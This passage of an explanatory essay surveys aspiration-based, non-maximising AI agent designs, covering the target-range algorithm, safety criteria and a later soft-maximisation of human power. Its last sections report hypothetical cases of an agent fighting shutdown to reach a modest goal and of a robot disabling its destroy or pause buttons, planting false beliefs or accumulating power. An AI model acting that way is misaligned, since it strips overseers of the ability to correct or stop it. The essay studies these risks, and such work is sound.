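A goal of this kind also escapes the argument that a consistent agent maximises expected utility. Suppose the commuter wants her expected travel time to be between 35 and 40 minutes. Route A fails at 30 minutes, and D fails at 41. But if she takes D with probability 10/11 and A with probability 1/11, her expected time is

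(10 × 41 + 1 × 30) / 11 = 40 minutes,

which is acceptable. A maximiser of expected utility can't prefer this gamble to both of the routes in it, because the gamble's utility is an average of theirs. The commuter violates the independence axiom, so no utility function over routes represents her goal.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong similarly argues that agents that maximise f(E(U)), where E(U) is expected utility and f is some function, generally don't rewrite themselves into maximisers of expected utility. The commuter's goal has this form if f is 1 for expected times between 35 and 40 and 0 otherwise.

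Violating the axiom causes a problem. Once the commuter has rolled her die and got A, she can expect a 30-minute trip, which is outside her range. If she applied the same goal again, she would have to roll again. An agent with such a goal therefore needs a rule for changing the goal as it acts.

### How the algorithm works

Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and a colleague provide such a rule in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024; slightly corrected version 2025). They assume that the agent can never return to a situation it has left, and that it has a correct model of the situations it may meet, the actions it can take in each, and the probability of every result.

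With a single measure, such as travel time, the program works as follows:

1. It starts from the possible final situations and works backwards. For every situation and every action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected time still to come.
2. In its present situation, it picks one action freely, by any rule the designer likes.
3. It also picks two possible counterweights, one that can lower the expected time and one that can raise it.
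4. It gives each of these actions its own target range by shifting the present range until it fits what the action makes possible. If the range is too wide to fit, the program shrinks it.
5. It sets a probability for each action so that the average of their ranges lies inside the present range. Among the probabilities that achieve this, it uses those that make the free action as likely as possible. Then it draws an action at random.
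6. It carries out the action, sees which situation results, converts the action's range into a range for the time still to come, and returns to step 2.

For the commuter, each route takes a fixed time, so its range is a single number. If she freely picks D, E or F, the expected time is too long, so she must sometimes take a faster route instead. The table shows how often she can take her free choice while keeping the expected time within 40 minutes.

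| Free choice | With A (30) | With B (34) | With C (36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (41) | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| E (45) | 67% | 55% | 44% |
| F (60) | 33% | 23% | 17% |

The more extreme the counterweight, the more often she can take the route she picked. If she freely picks C, she needs no counterweight and takes it every time.

Step 6 matters when chance plays a part. Suppose the commuter drives ten minutes to a junction, where the road ahead is equally likely to be clear or blocked. If it is clear, the rest of the trip will take 15 to 25 minutes, depending on how she drives. If it is blocked, the rest will take 25 to 45 minutes. When she sets out, she can therefore achieve any expected total time from 30 to 45 minutes. The middle of her target range, 37.5 minutes, is halfway between these limits.

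The program keeps this relative position. The halfway point is 20 minutes if the road is clear and 35 if it is blocked, so her new range is 17.5 to 22.5 minutes if the road is clear and 32.5 to 37.5 if it is blocked. Including the first ten minutes, the lower ends average 35 minutes and the upper ends average 40, as they should.

If she had kept her original range, the rest of the trip would have had to take 25 to 30 minutes on either road. She would have had to drive as slowly as possible on the clear road and take one of the fastest options on the blocked one. Adjusting the range lets her arrive early on good days and late on bad ones, without going to those extremes.

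Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total always lies in the original range, provided that the range contains a feasible value and the model is correct. The proof works backwards from the last step, using two facts. At each choice, the ranges of the possible actions average to a range inside the current one. At each chance event, the ranges for the possible next situations, plus the time just spent, average to a range inside the action's range. The result holds whichever actions the program picks freely.

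An agent can also start as a satisficer, with a range that extends up to the best possible result. As the program shifts and shrinks the range, its upper end may fall below the best result still available. Dima and colleagues point out that the agent then avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would. Armstrong worried about the opposite change, from satisficing towards maximising.

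### Good averages and bad trips

The guarantee covers only the average. The commuter can spend an hour on route F every third day, balance this with route A, and still average 40 minutes. An even simpler way to meet a target average is to decide at random whether to maximise or minimise for the whole task. Heitzig's group warns that a system told to restore the pre-industrial climate might then choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the probabilities set so that the average meets the target.

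The algorithm permits less extreme choices but doesn't require them. A designer can add a preference for actions that make the total less variable. For example, the standard deviation is about 3 minutes for the mixture of D and A, about 14 minutes for the mixture of F and A, and zero for C.

Setting targets for averages can make a hard problem easy. On the toll and free roads, finding a trip within $11 and 11 minutes meant solving a partition problem. If only the averages matter, the driver can toss a coin and take either every toll road or every free road. Half her trips then cost $22 and the other half take 22 minutes, so she averages $11 and 11 minutes. But neither kind of trip meets both limits, and she can't take the toll roads if she has only $11.

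This kind of goal therefore suits recurring tasks, such as a household's weekly shopping for apples, where a surplus one week can make up for a shortage the next. It suits a single flight much less well. For goals about particular events, Dima and colleagues can set limits on probabilities, such as at most a 1% chance of missing a meeting.

The algorithm also handles several measures at once. In one example, a shopper wants ten apples or oranges in total and will spend at most one euro per fruit. The set of acceptable averages has to be *convex*, meaning that every mixture of two acceptable results is also acceptable. Otherwise, randomly choosing between two acceptable plans could produce an unacceptable average. For example, if the commuter accepted averages of 30 to 35 or 45 to 50 minutes but nothing in between, tossing a coin between a 30-minute route and a 50-minute one would give her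 an average of 40 minutes, which is outside both ranges.

### What the algorithm itself optimises

In step 1, the program finds the policies with the lowest and highest expected times, which for the commuter are routes A and F. It therefore solves two exact optimisation problems before it makes its first choice, while an ordinary route planner solves one. *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, a sketch by the same project, handles several measures by using policies that each maximise a different weighted combination of them.

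The program also optimises during the task, when it looks for the largest version of the range that fits (step 4) and maximises the probability of the free action (step 5). All these calculations count as optimisation under Heitzig's forum footnote. His first law forbids optimising one's *behaviour*, which may allow an agent to calculate the fastest route without taking it. But the probability in step 5 directly determines what the agent does.

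The project's later working hypothesis is narrower and rules out only aiming to maximise functions of the world's state or its course over time. It seems to allow the maximisation in step 5, because the probability of the free action is a property of the policy, not of the world.

Travel time, however, is a fact about the world. The hypothesis therefore allows the search for the fastest route only if "aim" refers to what the agent tries to bring about. The project's definition of a maximiser supports this reading, since a maximiser must output the action with the highest expected value as well as find it. The program in the 2024 paper finds the fastest route but usually takes another.

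On this reading, the ban on optimising only forbids choosing an action *because* it scores highest on some measure of the world. An agent may find the cheapest flight from London to New York and tell the customer about it, but it may not book that flight just because it is the cheapest. This fits Heitzig's first reply to the commenter and answers the complaint that his agents would be useless for such questions.

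It also gives up some of the protection that a stricter ban would provide. An agent that never searches for extremes is unlikely to find the dangerous ones, but this agent has searched for them and stored the results. A programming error could make it follow the stored policies, and the algorithm sometimes follows them even without an error. In the project's simplest version, which aims at a single expected value, the agent may draw an action after which even the highest achievable expected total is below the target. It then behaves exactly like a maximiser for the rest of the task.

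Dima and colleagues prove the guarantee for any set of reference policies whose results surround the target, so it doesn't require the optimum. If the commuter knows only B, at 34 minutes, and E, at 45, she can use them as her limits and still guarantee an average between 35 and 40. She can no longer use Route A as a counterweight, so she takes it only if she freely picks it.

To set up the method, then, she only needs one policy on each side of the target. If she started from E, she could search for improvements and stop at B. That way, she couldn't tell whether other targets were feasible, such as an average of 32 minutes, or prove that 28 was impossible. Finding the exact extremes would help answer such questions, but a designer who wants to avoid optimisation could do without them.

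The project also assumes that designers must write the decision rule by hand, so that a maximiser can't emerge during training. This rules out an agent made of a single large neural network. A network could still supply the model of the world. Preliminary experiments by Dima and colleagues also suggest that a program with one measure can learn its reference policies by trial and error.

### Using the remaining freedom

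A target range alone does not answer Armstrong's complaint about undefined behaviour. If anything, the algorithm makes the gap easier to see, because the free choice in step 2 can be any action. Dima and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because the designer can use the free choice to improve safety and still keep the guarantee.

One option is to choose at random, as a quantiliser does. Heitzig prefers explicit criteria because he doubts that harmful actions are rare enough for random choice to be safe.

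The 2024 paper suggests a criterion called *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to cause disorder. Let H(s) be this potential in situation s, and let H(s, a) be the potential after taking action a there. In a final situation H is zero, and otherwise

H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where the sum covers all available actions. If chance plays no part, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of different courses of events the agent could still bring about. Using base 2, an agent that could still bring about eight different futures has a potential of 3 bits. An action that left it with only two would reduce this to 1 bit. A preference for such actions works against acquiring power, whatever the task is, so it also makes the agent less retargetable in Turner's sense.

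To calculate this potential, the program has to find the policy that would cause the most disorder. This is another maximisation that the agent performs without acting on the result.

Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. Dima and colleagues suggest adding the safety criteria into a single loss and choosing each action with probability proportional to e^(−β·loss), much as soft best-of-n does with scores. They advise against taking the action that scores best on the criteria, because that would bring back the dangers of optimisation. A larger β makes the agent more careful by these criteria but also brings it closer to optimising them.

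There is little evidence that this approach makes agents safer. The paper's main experiments measure computing effort. In random test problems with d measures, where d was at most eight, the program needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average to find suitable reference policies. A video also shows the method running on a five-by-five grid. Neither the experiments nor the video tests whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

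### Conflicts over modest goals

A reader of the project's introduction gave an example of how conflicting goals can be dangerous even without maximisation. An agent that aims to make only a few trillion paperclips may still fight people who would shut it down, because removing them could be the surest way to reach its target.

Heitzig's lower standard for the probability of success weakens this argument, since the agent doesn't need the surest way to succeed. But it removes the conflict only if the agent can meet that standard while still letting people stop it. Suppose people would stop the agent 20% of the time if it let them. It could then meet a required success rate of 75% without interfering, but it couldn't meet a rate of 95% without reducing their ability to stop it.

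Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem. In his view, these are ultimately conflicts between people, because an AI system's goals come from the tasks people give it, and no system can match everyone's goals at once. He thinks a powerful system should refuse a task, such as making a trillion paperclips, that would probably interfere with what others want. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan. He expects that such a jury would reject almost all maximising goals and accept mostly goals with limits, so he wants to know how an agent can pursue limited goals safely.

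Heitzig also argued that the amount matters, because people might survive if an agent converted 10% of the world, but not if it converted everything. He was replying to the objection that a world turned 10% into paperclips, with the rest full of other things we don't care about, is no better than one an optimiser has filled completely. Both claims can be true, because the objection assumes that the other 90% is also lost.

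Heitzig describes aiming at a target range as a potentially necessary ingredient of a safe agent, to be combined with other measures. The group does not claim that a target range alone makes an agent safe. Its necessity is unproven, since a maximiser with a good enough objective would be safe without it. Heitzig's argument depends on the claim that nobody can specify such an objective.

### A return to maximising, softly

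Heitzig's more recent work does give an AI system an objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design a robot that tries to increase people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The robot doesn't try to learn people's actual goals.

For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the probability that a person would achieve it if she tried. With the settings in the paper's experiment, her power in bits is

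W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Someone who can choose between two certain results has one bit of power. This falls to zero bits if the choice is between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. The measure also accounts for human error, so a robot that follows it won't offer so many options that people often pick the wrong one.

The robot adds up power across people in a way that favours those with little. Taking away a person's last choice between two options, which reduces her power from one bit to zero, lowers the total by more than the robot could raise it by giving any amount of extra power to someone who already has at least one bit. The robot also counts power in later periods, but gives less weight to the distant future.

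Each action a has a long-term value Q(a), which is always negative, and the robot chooses it with probability proportional to

(−Q(a))^(−β).

If β is zero, the robot chooses at random. As β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite so that the robot explores. They also do so because their measure may miss some subtle aspect of power, which full maximisation would drive to a very bad level. They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes on this danger.

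The experiment used β = 5. At this setting, the robot takes the better of two actions 97% of the time if their Q values are −1 and −2, but only 62% of the time if the values are −1 and −1.1. The robot is therefore close to a maximiser when the differences are large, which may be where an error in the measure matters most.

In the experiment, a locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach.

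The paper's analysis of other situations is less reassuring. A robot with both a pause button and a destroy button would generally disable the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the robot's help. If the robot estimated that its help was very valuable, it might disable the pause button too. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when this increased their overall power, or gain more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to count such effects as undesirable, because the effects occur only when they increase total human power, as the paper measures it. They ask independent researchers to test the whole approach for flaws. A successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), still uses soft maximisation and lists the same side effects.

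This work is hard to reconcile with the earlier working hypothesis, which ruled out aiming to maximise a function of the state of the world. The paper measures human power as such a function, and the robot favours actions that lead to more of it over time. The robot chooses randomly, but it can still be an optimiser by Heitzig's own standard, since he classed quantilisers as optimisers of a regularised reward. At each decision, the formula above gives exactly the probabilities that maximise the average of −log(−Q) plus a bonus of 1/β times the randomness of the choice.

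Heitzig still distrusts full maximisation and attempts to specify human welfare. But at least in this line of work, he has moved from rejecting every objective to looking for a better one and for a limit on how hard the robot pursues it. A designer who still wanted to follow the original idea could use the same measure as a constraint, letting the robot choose any plan that keeps everyone's expected power at or above its present level.
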